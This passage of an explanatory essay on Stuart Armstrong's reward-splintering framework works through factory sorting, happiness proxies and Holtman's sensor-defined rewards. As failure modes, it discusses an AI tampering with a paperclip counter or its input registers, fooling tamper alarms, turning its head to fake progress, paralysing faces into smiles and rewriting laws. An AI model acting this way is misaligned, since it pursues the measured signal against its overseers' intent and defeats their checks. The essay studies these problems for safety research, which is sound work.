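The last row of the table contains a more serious problem. Suppose the added object is an ordinary rube (a red, smooth, dark cube that contains palladium). The rule "count red objects, except this one" gives 10, while all the others give 11. This rule is still a refactoring, because none of the old batches contained the object. So under the bare definition, the reward has splintered even though nothing unusual has happened.

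We can construct the same kind of exception for any new object and any reward. Armstrong noted that even leaving the old batch in place for a few more seconds would be enough, since a rule could make an exception for those seconds. If a definition counted such exceptions, every reward would splinter at every moment, so the definition would be useless as a warning.

Armstrong compared the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue". An object is grue if someone examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined later. Similarly, the old batches fit both "count red" and "count red, except this one".

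His remedy was to consider only natural refactorings, which have a simple definition and need only approximate the old reward. Requiring a simple definition rules out the exception for one object and the mix with billion-sized weights. Because the match can be approximate, one furred cube among a billion rubes makes no difference. Short rules such as "count red" and "count smooth" can still disagree about a substantial share of the new cases. Neither is simpler, so simplicity can't be used to decide between them. Nor should it be, because if half the cubes in a new batch are furred, the program has no way to determine which count its reward was for.

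The remedy works well against exceptions for a single object. No feature in M₁ distinguishes an ordinary rube from the other ten, so an exception for it requires an extra feature, such as a serial number or time of arrival.

But some unwanted rules are short and need no extra feature. If no old batch contained more than ten rubes, the rule "count red objects, up to a maximum of ten" fits every old batch but gives 10 for a new batch with eleven. Any plausible measure of simplicity would allow this rule. If the rube bin holds only ten objects, it might be the right one.

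### How much simplicity can settle

Goodman's puzzle also shows why a preference for short definitions is hard to justify. The definition of grue seems longer than that of green because it mentions a date. But suppose a speaker starts with grue and "bleen", which means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. That speaker needs the date to define green, as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

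Armstrong's own warning about temperature and divergence from standard temperature raises the same difficulty, and we can reproduce it in the factory. Suppose we replace texture with a feature called "matching", which applies to an object whose texture is the usual one for its colour. Colour and matching together carry the same information as colour and texture, but "count smooth" becomes "count the objects that are red and matching, or blue and not matching". If only rules with a single feature qualify as simple, "count smooth" is no longer natural. The remaining one-feature rules, "count red", "count cubes" and "count dark", all agree about red, furred, dark cubes, so a batch full of them would not splinter the reward. The same batch does splinter the reward for someone who lists texture as a feature, even though the objects and their probabilities are the same in both descriptions.

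Armstrong also required the features to have simple definitions, but this doesn't favour one set of features over another. Matching can be defined from colour and texture, or texture from colour and matching, and the two definitions are about equally long. Measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program helps only a little. Changing the programming language changes that length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the rule, but the rules for counting rubes are so short that this amount could easily exceed the differences between their lengths.

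In a factory, a good practical reason to prefer texture is that a touch sensor can register it without any information about colour, while registering "matching" requires information about both. This reason is less helpful for the kind of system in *Reward splintering for AI design*, which creates its own features, because those features needn't correspond to any one sensor or human word.

The accepted error on the old cases is also hard to set. Suppose every rube contains palladium, as do 2% of bleggs (Yudkowsky's figure). In a batch of 1,000 rubes and 1,000 bleggs, counting the objects that contain palladium gives 1,020, which is 2% more than the number of rubes. In Armstrong's batch of a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, 20 billion bleggs contain palladium, so the same rule gives 21 billion, or 21 times the number of rubes. With an accepted error of 5%, "count palladium" is an approximate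 refactoring in the first batch but not in the second, although 2% of bleggs contain palladium in both.

The factory presumably sorts the objects for their metal, so the owner might well prefer "count palladium" to "count red". But if the program has to match the old colour labels exactly, it must reject "count palladium" in both batches. If the accepted error is large enough to admit that rule in the second batch, it will admit almost any rule. *Reward splintering for AI design* replaces the yes-or-no test with a numerical score, but leaves open how to measure complexity and where to set the threshold.

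A reader of Armstrong's 2020 post objected that some exceptions are correct. For example, the factory manager might keep one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting machine should leave these two alone, but "sort every rube except that one" has the same form as the contrived rule that a preference for simplicity was supposed to exclude. The reader thought deferring to people could solve the problem, but worried about a program that tracks too few features to detect when the natural extension is inappropriate.

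The objection succeeds against a program that has no feature for being on display. It can express the exception only by naming the object, so a preference for simplicity leads it to empty the display case. If the program does have the feature, "count red objects that are not on display" is a short rule that fits the old batches as well as "count red" does. With ten rubes on the belt and one in the case, the first rule gives 10 and the second gives 11. The reward has splintered because the rules now disagree, which gives the program a good reason to ask the manager.

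A short note, *Reward splintering as reverse of interpretability*, says that a program may have to depart from a simple instruction, but should do so with as little complexity, distortion or manipulation as possible. In the display case example, ignoring the case keeps the rule simpler, but making an exception distorts the manager's intention less. The program can't weigh one against the other without information about what the manager intended.

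### Where exact refactorings can disagree

The exact refactorings in these examples disagree only about new cases. This is true of exact refactorings in general. Suppose R∗₁ and R∗₂ are both exact refactorings of R. For every matched environment e∗,

R∗₁(e∗) = R(q(e∗)) = R∗₂(e∗).

Exact refactorings can therefore differ only outside E∗₀. If every refined environment is matched, so that E∗₀ = E∗, then R∘q is the only exact refactoring.

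Conversely, if even one refined environment lies outside E∗₀, an exact refactoring can assign it any reward value, so infinitely many exact refactorings exist. The problem of the single excepted rube is an example.

The independent feature extensions in *Technical model refinement formalism* always meet this condition for uniqueness. In the planet example, if the old reward was for keeping the planets in their orbits, the only exact refactoring gives the same reward however fast they turn. The later example of honour raises the separate question of whether a reward should always be the same for all members of a fibre.

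Uniqueness also doesn't guarantee that the refactoring is natural, since stating R∘q in the new features may take a long list of conditions.

Approximate refactorings can disagree about old cases. If each may differ from R∘q by at most ε on any matched environment, two of them can differ from each other by at most 2ε there, when one is too high and the other too low. Matched environments alone can't splinter the reward if the accepted margin of disagreement is at least 2ε, but they can if it is smaller. For example, suppose ε is 0.1, the margin is 0.15, and the old reward for an ordinary rube is 1. Rules that give the rube 0.9 and 1.1 are both acceptable approximations, but they differ by 0.2, so the reward splinters on a case that the old model already covered. The two tolerances should therefore be chosen together.

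The result also makes the choice of q more important, because q determines which environments belong to E∗₀. Armstrong described the map from M₁ to M as forgetting shape and luminance. Taken literally, this map applies to any object that is red and smooth or blue and furred, whatever its shape. It sends a red, smooth, dark egg to "red and smooth", so the egg is a version of an old case and must score 1. Counting cubes gives the egg 0, so it isn't an exact refactoring. A red, smooth, glowing cube rules out counting dark objects in the same way. Of the weighted mixes, only those of red and smooth remain.

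Under this wide map, 8 of the 16 kinds of object are versions of old cases. To keep all four counts, we have to either restrict q to actual rubes and bleggs, which leaves only 2 kinds, or ignore the other kinds because their probability is zero, as Armstrong did. The choice of map has no effect until a red, smooth egg comes down the belt. The wide map already determines the egg's reward, but under the narrow one, "count red" and "count cubes" give it different rewards, so the program should request clarification.

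As with the hospital's oxygen deliveries, we can't tell from the coarse model which map is right. Its owner may have left out shape because it didn't matter, or may never have seen a red object that wasn't a cube.

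## Colour and shape: why the order of refinements changes the answer

The choice of map also matters when an agent refines its model more than once. The agent can end up with a different goal, or miss a warning, depending on whether it meets new objects before or after it learns to describe them better. Armstrong showed this with four small models of the factory's objects.

In the training environment, every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg. In the general environment, colour and shape are independent, so there are also red eggs and blue cubes. A model's features can be colour alone or both colour and shape.

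| Model | Features | Environment | Refines |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-training | Colour | Training | – |
| C-general | Colour | General | C-training |
| CS-training | Colour and shape | Training | C-training |
| CS-general | Colour and shape | General | All three of the others |

The original reward belongs to C-training and gives one point for each red object.

### Three routes to the richest model

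A program that moves from C-training to C-general encounters red eggs, but it records both them and red cubes as "red" and gives both a point. When it later adds shape and reaches CS-general, red eggs already earn a point and blue cubes earn nothing, so the reward is still "count red objects".

A program that goes directly from C-training to CS-general has only red cubes and blue eggs as old cases. "Count cubes" fits these as well as "count red" does.

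| Object | Occurs in training | Count red | Count cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Blue egg | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Red egg | No | 1 | 0 |
| Blue cube | No | 0 | 1 |

If each of the two new objects can earn either 1 or 0, the reward splinters because there are four possible rules, all of them short: count red objects, count cubes, count objects that are red or cubes, and count red cubes.

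The remaining route goes through CS-training. In that model, "count red" and "count cubes" describe the same reward function, because they give the same score to every object that occurs. They give different scores once the program moves to CS-general and encounters a red egg. The program therefore gets a warning if it adds shape to its model before leaving training, but not if it leaves training first.

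The disagreement can be hard to see in the totals. In a batch of 100 objects with 25 of each kind, both rules give 50 points, although they disagree about half the objects. But a program that can choose what goes on the belt could fill it with 100 red eggs, which earn 100 points under one rule and none under the other.

### Refactorings of refactorings

Armstrong observed that refactoring is transitive: a refactoring of a refactoring is also a refactoring of the original reward. To see why, take a map q₁ from a second model back to the first, and a map q₂ from a third model back to the second. If R′ is a refactoring of R, and R″ is a refactoring of R′, then

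R″(e) = R′(q₂(e)) = R(q₁(q₂(e)))

for every environment e that the two maps together trace back to the first model. "Count red objects" passes this test on all three routes.

He added that natural refactoring need not be transitive, and that the reward has no natural refactoring directly from C-training to CS-general. This makes sense if "natural" means that there is only one reasonable candidate. If it means only that a rule is simple and fits the old cases, "count red" is natural on the direct route too, but so is "count cubes". Each step of the route through C-general has only one reasonable candidate, but the direct move has more than one, so the reward splinters only on the direct move.

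Naturalness can also fail to carry over because small errors add up. Suppose an approximate refactoring may be wrong by up to 5%, and each of two refinements yields a rule that misses 4% of the previous reward. Each step is acceptable, but the final rule gives only 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.92 of the original reward, an error of about 8%, which is over the limit. Simplicity can fail in the same way, since several short amendments can add up to a long rule.

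### Which new cases count as old ones

The routes give different results because they use different sets of matched environments, E∗₀. On the route through C-general, q₂ discards shape, so it sends a red egg to "red", and q₁ then sends "red" in C-general to "red" in C-training. The combined map is defined for all four kinds of object, but the direct map only for the two that occurred in training.

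| Route | Objects that count as old cases | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Through C-general | All four kinds | Count red |
| Through CS-training | Red cubes and blue eggs | Count red, count cubes and others |
| Direct | Red cubes and blue eggs | Count red, count cubes and others |

Once every kind of object is matched, the route through C-general leaves only one exact refactoring. But the program learned nothing about the goal along that route. It classed red eggs as old cases only because it could not distinguish them from red cubes.

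The two colour-only models can be identical. For single objects, each has two environments, "red" and "blue", and if half the objects are red in each setting, the probabilities match too. F, E and Q are then the same in C-training and C-general, so the routes differ only in the map. As with the gases, E can record only limits that the model's features can express, so neither colour-only model can record that all the red objects in training were cubes.

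The route through C-general is sometimes the right one. If a supervisor labels red eggs in the general environment as rubes, then red eggs are old cases, and the labels rule out "count cubes". But it is a mistake to treat the program's own guess about red eggs as one of the supervisor's labels.

### Testing against the training data

Armstrong's rule is that when a reward comes from a training environment, the AI should check for splintering directly against a model of that environment, not against its own earlier refactorings. *Reward splintering for AI design* applies the same principle to data. The AI compares candidate rewards on the original labelled examples and adds new labels when people answer its questions. A verdict on a red egg therefore changes the comparison only if it comes from a supervisor rather than from the AI itself.

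The rule requires the program to keep its training model, or the data behind it, for as long as it pursues the goal, and to redescribe the old cases whenever it gains a feature. C-training contains only colours, so before the program can consider "count cubes", it has to find out what shape the training objects were. *Reward splintering for AI design* has the AI run through its old data again to look for each new feature.

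The program can easily check the shapes of its training objects if it kept photographs of them. If it kept only a list of colours, the shapes are lost. Photographs won't show a feature such as metal content, which someone would have to measure in the original objects. If those objects are gone, the program can't check whether "count the objects with palladium" fits the training cases. It then has to treat that rule as a candidate, and request clarification if the answer would affect what it does.

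The number of candidates also grows. With the factory's four features, 14 kinds of object have no score, so there are already 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible yes-or-no rules. Most are too complicated to count as natural, but each new feature that happened to match colour in training adds another short rule. Following Armstrong's rule for years will probably raise many more questions than relying on the program's latest reward.

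The new environment can limit these questions, since a rival rule matters only if its feature varies independently of the others there. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong gave the example of images showing one digit above a copy of itself. Every curve of either digit could serve as a feature, and the unlabelled images show which of these features vary independently. After using the training data to identify the rules that fit, the program therefore needs the new data to identify which of their disagreements matter.

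### Classifiers that agree for different reasons

The same reasoning applies to the colour-and-texture program and the shape-and-luminance program, which share no features but agree throughout training. Armstrong argued that if both later move to a model with all four features, they will also agree about whether the reward has a natural refactoring.

This follows from the definition if both programs use the same matched environments. Their old rewards give the training objects identical scores, so any rule that fits one reward also fits the other.

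The agreement can fail if each program uses only its own features to decide whether a case is old. Given a red, furred, dark cube, the shape-and-luminance program classifies it as an ordinary rube because it was trained on many dark cubes. The colour-and-texture program was never trained on an object that was both red and furred, so it can detect a problem. The programs will agree about the cube only if both compare it with the training objects on all four features, as Armstrong's rule requires.

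An engineer interpreting an AI's concept is in a similar position to one of these programs. She might believe that the AI's category "rube" means "red object" and find no exceptions in 10,000 training images. The AI could still be using shape. She could distinguish the two explanations by seeing how the AI classifies one red egg, but not by checking another 10,000 images from the same source.

Armstrong's proposed check on the panda classifier takes account of this. The engineers' examples, which they don't use to train the classifier, include unusual hair patterns as well as typical pandas. His example of an image that could reveal a mismatch is an adversarial image, made to fool a classifier, that the AI classifies as a gibbon.

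A mismatch doesn't show which concept has changed, because the engineers' description also has to extend to new images. "White hair on the body" is clear enough for photographs of animals but less clear for a cartoon or a stuffed toy, so the interpretation can splinter even if the classifier's category does not.

### New inputs and new features

Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), objected to treating new inputs and new features as one problem. His example was the classifier trained on black cats and white dogs. It takes colour pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, and its features can already identify every possible picture, so it needs no new feature to represent a white cat.

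In the terms of *Technical model refinement formalism*, the arrival of white cats is an environment extension, while the move from C-training to CS-training adds a feature but no new objects. Calling both changes "refinements" is partly a choice of terminology.

Holtman's more important point is that engineers can protect a system from unfamiliar inputs by improving its surroundings or helping it detect that they have changed, but have to alter how it learns to protect it from harmful changes to its own features. Armstrong replied that insights about one problem may apply to the other. He was mainly interested in what an agent could do for itself once it suspected trouble, ideally without anyone switching it off. Holtman agreed that the options at that stage might be much the same for both problems, so they disagreed more about prevention than about how to respond.

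The distinction also affects whether an agent can detect a problem. A picture of a white cat differs from the training pictures in pixels that the classifier already receives, so a test for unfamiliar inputs could detect it. No test that uses only colour can distinguish a red egg from a red cube, so a colour-only program must first gain a feature for shape and then return to its training data.

Holtman warned that measures of uncertainty can prevent many failures but can't guarantee that an agent will foresee every dangerous situation. Armstrong answered that he saw detection as a matter of degree, and as one part of an automated process for handling such situations. His answer is reasonable for the white cat. But a colour-only program has just one candidate reward, so its measure of splintering would be zero no matter how many red eggs it encountered.

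### Rewards defined on sensors

Holtman proposed avoiding reward splintering by defining the reward only on symbols that every later model will keep. These symbols would represent the agent's physical sensor readings or the commands to its actuators (motors and other parts that act on the world). The agent could then change the rest of its model without changing the definition of its reward.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* explains how this would work for sensors. The agent plans with an internal model of the world. One function, sr, extracts the sensor readings from a real world state, and another, srp, extracts the predicted readings from a model state. The two sets of readings must closely agree, both for the present state and for the state that follows any possible action. The reward function then uses only the readings from srp, so the rest of the model can be almost a black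 box. This is a considerable advantage when people can't interpret the system's internal features.

For the factory, the reward might be the number of times a camera registers "red". Adding a feature for shape would not change this reward, so all three routes would lead to the same rule. But they agree because the designer has decided in advance that every object that reads red counts as an old case. The result is the same as on the route through C-general. It suits an owner who wants red objects, but an owner who wants cubes will receive red eggs without warning.

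Holtman acknowledged the problem from the heart monitor example and illustrated it with an agent that makes paperclips. A sensor counts the paperclips and sends the total to input registers in the agent's computer, and the reward is the number in those registers. He pointed out that this makes the agent an "input register value optimizer". It can raise the number by making paperclips, but also by altering the sensor or the registers. If tampering could produce a reading of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, even a 1% chance of success would give a far higher expected reward than any number of paperclips the agent could actually make.

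The paper proposes several protections. One caps the reward at, for example, 5,000 per time step, a high estimate of what the agent could really produce. At that cap, a 1% chance of tampering successfully is worth at most 50 per step. The cap may not be enough if tampering is reliable, so Holtman added alarm sensors around the paperclip counter and the computer. If B is the most the agent could gain by tampering, the penalty for setting off an alarm might be 200B. An agent with a 99% chance of avoiding the alarm would still face an expected penalty of 0.01 × 200B = 2B, twice the possible gain. These protections depend on how accurately the agent's model represents the alarms, and Holtman noted that a highly intelligent agent might find an easy way to fool them.

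Even perfect alarms would only keep the agent from tampering with the reading, for example by painting over the camera lens. They wouldn't help it decide whether a red egg should count.

Even with fixed symbols, there is still a need to choose between rules that fit the same data. Holtman showed that a model can match every recorded observation and still ignore the agent's actions, for example by using a giant lookup table of past results. Since the records alone can't rule this out, a learning system has to prefer compact models, much as Armstrong has to prefer simple refactorings. Holtman's problem is easier because it concerns predictions. An agent can discover that the lookup table is wrong by trying random actions, but no such experiment can show that "count cubes" is wrong, because the competing rules make the same predictions about a red egg and differ only in the value they give it.

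## Happiness: survey clicks, smiles and humanoid robots

A factory owner who sees a red egg can usually decide whether it belongs with the rubes. But when the goal is to make people happy, even the person who set it may have no settled opinion about a new case.

Happy people usually feel well, smile, tell others that they are happy and have typical levels of brain chemicals such as serotonin. *Reward splintering for AI design* treats happiness as a label for a bundle of features like these, which normally occur together but don't have to. Someone with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling. A simple program that endlessly prints "I am happy" has only one of the features. People with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, lack the continuity of experience that we normally assume when we call someone happy. Armstrong's instinct was to count people with amnesia as happy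 and to find a different term for the program, but he regarded both as judgement calls.

Convenience could settle such questions if happiness were only a descriptive term. Historians find nationality more useful than eye colour, geneticists find the opposite, and neither choice hurts anyone. But an AI that has to increase happiness acts on its definition, so if the definition leaves out people with amnesia, the AI can sacrifice their well-being to its other goals without counting it as a loss. *Value generalisation 2*, from Armstrong's 2026 sequence, points out that observation can correct an empirical concept but not a value. An AI might predict events better without the concept "human", but no experiment could show that it should drop humans from its goals.

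### The reward as one feature among others

In the 2021 version of the framework, where a model is M = (F, Q), people give the reward feature R a numerical value for each situation in a training set D. Q then relates R to the AI's own features, as the gas laws relate temperature to pressure. The AI looks for features that explain R in order to find out what its goal might mean.

In Armstrong's example, an AI deals with people one at a time, and each person clicks "happy" or "disappointed" afterwards. The model starts with three features: the click, the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and R. People give R the value 1 for a happy click and 0 for a disappointed one, so R equals the click throughout D.

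Now the AI adds a feature for whether the person arrived in a good mood, which improves its predictions. Suppose 90% of the people who arrive cheerful click "happy", compared with 60% of the others. R still equals the click in every training case, so Armstrong concluded that the reward extends without difficulty.

He was right about the reward as specified, but the people who specified it may not like the result. If half the visitors arrive cheerful, an AI that serves everyone scores 0.75 on average, and one that turns away anyone in a bad mood scores 0.9. A reward for improving people's moods would avoid this, but it doesn't fit D, because the cheerful visitors' happy clicks also earned a full point. The mood split could therefore matter a great deal to the owners even though it doesn't count as a problem in the framework.

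Next, the AI adds a feature for smiling and looks for it in the old data. Suppose the smile agrees with the click in 98 of 100 interactions. R might now depend on the click, the smile or some mixture of the two. Armstrong says that at this stage the rewarded feature has splintered but the reward has not. The two features are so closely correlated that, judging by the AI's data, maximising one also maximises the other.

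The reward splinters when the AI encounters many cases in which clicks and smiles don't match. Some visitors smile but leave before filling out the survey, and some bored visitors click "happy" at random. Armstrong thought smiling was a much more reliable sign of happiness than clicking, because the survey is an artificial measure. But D isn't enough to establish this, because people assigned its rewards based on the clicks.

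### Two goals that had never conflicted

A reward can also splinter when every feature in it belongs in the goal. Armstrong imagined an AI that works as both a police officer and a social worker. In some training cases people filled out a happiness survey and there was no law to enforce, while in others there was a law to enforce but no survey. The reward was 1 if the relevant goal was met and 0 otherwise.

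Suppose the AI then fines a speeding driver, who fills out a survey and clicks "disappointed". The AI has enforced the law and made someone unhappy. At least three simple rules fit all the training cases:

| Rule | Law enforced, driver unhappy |
|---|---|
| Average the goals that apply | 0.5 |
| Require every goal that applies | 0 |
| Require at least one goal that applies | 1 |

Collecting more training cases of the same two kinds would not help the AI, because it needs to know how its supervisors would weigh one goal against the other, and no case in D contains both.

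A new feature can sometimes reunite a divided reward. The AI might notice that its programmers approve of both happy people and law enforcement. It could then treat both as instances of a more general goal, approval, and give the fine a reward of 1 if the programmers approve of it. This works only if they have an opinion about the fine. Approval can also divide, because they might approve after reading a report of the incident but disapprove after watching a video of it.

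The AI's own power can also break correlations, as red paint could in the factory. During training, the law either stays fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the AI. If the AI later becomes powerful enough to influence legislation, it could achieve perfect enforcement by replacing difficult laws with ones that nobody breaks. No earlier officer had this power, so past records would contain no sign that a law could be enforced without being worth enforcing.

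### Measuring the conflict

To detect these situations, *Reward splintering for AI design* first scores every candidate reward r by how well it fits the training set:

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)).

Here d(r, R) is the distance between r and R on D, and c(r) is the complexity of r. A rule with no errors and a complexity of 1 scores e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. With a complexity of 2, it would score e⁻² ≈ 0.14.

The AI then calculates m(r), the highest expected value of r that it could achieve if it chose its policy to maximise r alone. The amount of splintering is

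S = Σ f(r)m(r) − m(Σ f(r)r).

The first term uses the best policy for each candidate, while the second uses a single policy for the weighted mixture of all the candidates. S is therefore the loss from having to compromise on one policy.

Suppose clicks and smiles each have a weight of one half, and the AI can choose among three policies. The scores are average rewards per visitor.

| Policy | Clicks | Smiles | Equal mix |
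|---|---|---|---|
| Click "happy" on behalf of unamused visitors | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tell jokes and never offer the survey | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Give good service | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The best achievable value is 1 for clicks and 1 for smiles, so their weighted sum is 1. The best achievable value of the mixture is 0.7, from good service, so S = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the AI improves its service until everyone clicks "happy" and smiles, the third policy scores (1, 1) and S falls to 0. S is zero whenever one policy is best for every candidate, although Armstrong described it as always positive. It can't be negative, because no policy can score higher on a candidate than that candidate's best policy.

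S measures conflict between the best policies, not disagreement about particular states. Even if half of all past visitors had smiled without clicking or clicked without smiling, S would be 0 if the AI could now get both from everyone. S would also be 0 if good service were the only available policy, because the AI would have no choice to make. It would rise to 0.3 once the AI learned how to click the button itself and how to avoid offering the survey. S therefore changes with the AI's power, as it should if powerful agents can break correlations that used to hold.

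But a bad policy can also have a low S. An AI could score (1, 1) by clicking the button itself and paralysing each visitor's face into a smile, which would maximise both clicks and smiles and make S 0. S can detect this problem only if the candidates include one on which the policy scores badly, such as how the visitor feels.

The result also depends on the scale of each reward. If a smile is worth 10 points instead of 1, the weighted sum of the best values is 5.5. The best policy for the mixture is now to tell jokes, which scores 5, so S rises to 0.5. If clicks are also worth 10 points, S is 3, ten times its original value, although the conflict is the same. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change S.

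The distance term partly controls the scale, since a rule that gives 10 points for an ordinary smile matches R poorly, but it doesn't constrain rewards outside D. A rule could give the right reward in every training case and 10¹⁰⁰ points for some state that nobody has seen, and that number takes only a few symbols to write. Two such rules that favour incompatible states would dominate S despite their low scores for fit. A cap on rewards, like the one Holtman proposed for his paperclip agent, would help.

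The weights depend on how the AI measures distance, which Armstrong left open. In the 100 training interactions, the smile rule makes two errors and the click rule makes none. Suppose the rules are equally complex and we rescale their weights to add up to 1. If d is the average error, the click rule has a weight of 0.505 and the smile rule has 0.495. If d is the number of errors, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and S falls from about 0.3 to 0.12. With 10,000 interactions and the same error rate, the smile rule makes 200 errors, so its weight is almost zero and the AI would detect no splintering.

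### The signal and what it stands for

The owners used clicks as a sign of happiness. If they had wanted the clicks themselves, it would be reasonable to use more data to rule out smiles. People sometimes press the wrong button or click "happy" out of politeness, so even a perfect description of how visitors felt would differ from R in a few cases. The click rule always matches R because people copied R from the clicks.

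This is wireheading, in which an AI pursues the signal used to measure success instead of success itself. Armstrong told AXRP that the wireheaded explanation is always the best one for the training data, because it fits the data perfectly. His example was an AI that learns from videos of happy people and then fills the universe with such videos.

Armstrong nevertheless thought that the intended goal would usually be easy to find. An AI's world model, if it is good, already includes the people outside the videos, whose reactions and hormones correspond to what the videos show. Their happiness explains the training data much more simply than stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons do. If designers can rule out the wireheaded explanation, the next best one may be close to what they want. Armstrong called this a strong belief that he had not proved. Several explanations could also be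 the next best, including real happiness, a convincing performance of happiness and the expressions on people's faces.

The factory program, which had five features for the objects and five for its detectors' signals, faced the same kind of split and could notice it once its model allowed for detector errors. *Immobile AI makes a move* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a planned test in which the signal and the goal diverge as soon as the agent can move. The agent starts in a fixed position in a simulated 3D world. It has a laser for moving objects and earns rewards for dragging black cubes into the lower right corner of its view, so that a second agent can collect them. It then gains the ability to walk around but receives no further training about its reward.

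In one obvious and very conservative extension of the reward, the agent returns to its starting position, looks straight ahead and resumes work with the laser. In the wireheaded extension, the agent turns its head so that a cube moves down and to the right in its view while the cube itself stays where it is. The camera is working properly in this case, and no tampering alarm would go off. Armstrong wanted to know whether an agent could generate both kinds of extension by itself and what it would need to choose the right one.

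In a discussion of *Value generalisation 2*, he argued that designers can describe standard failures such as wireheading, and so can make avoiding them a requirement. That seems feasible for head-turning, where the object and its image are clearly different. It's harder for happiness, because an AI could manipulate a person's statement that they are happy, yet that statement is also some of the best evidence available about how the person feels.

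### Features that never varied in training

Even an AI whose goal is about smiling faces rather than pictures of them can generalize that goal badly. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers an AI that learns the simplest concept separating smiling faces from everything else in its training cases. That concept might also cover tiny molecular smiley faces. Similarly, someone who learns "odd numbers" from examples such as 3 and 19 will also accept −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, even though they differ from the examples in other ways.

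In Armstrong's version, an AI learns to distinguish happy humans from sad ones and then replaces the humans with humanoid robots. Its training examples, happy and sad, were all human, so being human did not help predict the reward.

In principle, S could detect this problem. "Smiles" and "smiles on a human face" both fit the training data, and they conflict if it's easier to make robots smile. But an AI would have to consider a very large number of such rules. If 20 features were constant in training, a rule could require any combination of them, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible rules. In 2020 Armstrong proposed a more general approach, which penalises any state that would have been unusual in the training environment.

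The penalty is log Q(e), where Q(e) is the probability of state e in the training model. It is zero for a state that is certain to occur and becomes more negative as states become rarer. Armstrong combined it with the reward by multiplication:

(max R − R(e)) × log Q(e),

where max R is the highest reward in training. The AI tries to make this product as large as possible, and the largest possible value is 0.

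Unfortunately, the first factor is zero for every state with the maximum reward, so the penalty disappears in the states the AI is trying to reach. The table shows four states with invented probabilities and uses natural logarithms. Its last column adds a tenth of the penalty to the reward instead of multiplying.

| State | Q(e) | R(e) | (max R − R) × log Q | R + 0.1 log Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
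| Happy human | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Unhappy human | 0.499998 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.07 |
| Smiling robot | 0.000001 | 1 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Human made happy by a new kind of music | 0.000001 | 1 | 0 | −0.38 |

Under the product, the smiling robot scores the same as the happy human and higher than a human who is almost completely happy. A human state with a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.1 would score 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.23, compared with the robot's 0.

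Armstrong mentioned that other formulas could work, such as adding a multiple of the penalised reward to the original one. If the penalised reward is the product above, this doesn't break the tie, because the added term is zero for both states. Adding a multiple of log Q instead breaks the tie, giving the happy human a score of 0.93 and the robot −0.38.

The drawback is that all novelty scores poorly. The person who enjoys a new kind of music gets the same score as the robot, and both rank below an unhappy human. Reducing the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.05 puts the music lover ahead of the unhappy human, at 0.31 against −0.03, but it also puts the robot ahead.

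Scores also depend on how detailed the model is. Suppose the AI adds 20 independent yes-or-no features that only humans have, such as details of their digestion, and each value is equally likely. "Happy human" then divides into about a million states, each with a probability of about 0.0000005. Each of these states now scores −0.46, while the robot still scores −0.38, so the robot becomes the better choice because the model describes people in more detail.

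Armstrong anticipated part of this problem. He suggested grouping similar states together before calculating the penalty, and setting a lower limit on the penalty because the logarithm of zero is infinitely negative. But the AI has to identify which states are similar in the ways that matter, and grouping robots with humans would remove the protection.

Developers of large language models use a related penalty when they train a model further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts its behaviour towards whatever earns reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes how this penalty keeps the new policy close to the original one, known as the base policy. If p(a) is the probability of an action under the new policy and b(a) is its probability under the base policy, the penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

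KL = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/b(a)).

A policy that always takes an action with a base probability of one in a million has a divergence of 13.8, the same size as log Q for the robot. But an action that both policies take one time in a million adds nothing. Describing ordinary behaviour in more detail therefore doesn't make it look dangerous, whereas with log Q it can. The penalty still limits what a system can achieve. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* acknowledges that the approach gives up optimal policies to avoid catastrophic ones.

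### Letting some features vary

Armstrong expected his penalty to be too restrictive for practical use. If time is one of the features, every moment after training is unprecedented. If the humans in the training set all share a trait, the AI will penalise anyone who lacks it.

One solution is to add examples to the training set. If it contains both humans and robots, and people label the robots as failures, the difference appears in R and the penalty isn't needed for it. This protects only against alternatives that somebody thought of.

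The other solution is to let chosen features vary without a penalty. In the table, we can tell the AI to ignore the kind of music when it calculates Q. The two happy human states then count as one, with a probability of 0.500001. This raises the music lover's score from −0.38 to 0.93, while the robot's stays at −0.38.

Armstrong applied the same idea to medicine. Successfully treated cancer patients recover and live longer, but they also complain about pain and pay more taxes. An AI that learned from their records should preserve their recovery and let pain and taxes change. Similarly, designers could allow brain activity and digestion to vary separately, so that a medical AI concentrates on the brain. Armstrong warned that each extra freedom to vary creates more ways for things to go wrong.

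The AI can't tell from the records which features to let vary. In another of his examples, an AI learns to drive people to the airport from journeys on which every passenger survived and every car was yellow. Those journeys give no evidence that survival matters more than the colour of the car. Somebody has to tell the AI which constant features people value, so the log Q penalty can't identify value-relevant splits by itself. It can only hold all the features near their old values until people have specified which ones they value.

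*AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, Armstrong's outline of a research project, approaches this choice by observation. It builds on Victoria Krakovna's work on side effects, the unwanted changes an AI causes while pursuing its goal. In one of her simulated environments, a sushi roll travels along a conveyor belt towards a person who wants to eat it, and the agent should leave it alone. In another, a vase is about to fall off the belt and smash. The agent should take the vase off the belt and not put it back afterwards to restore the original course of events.

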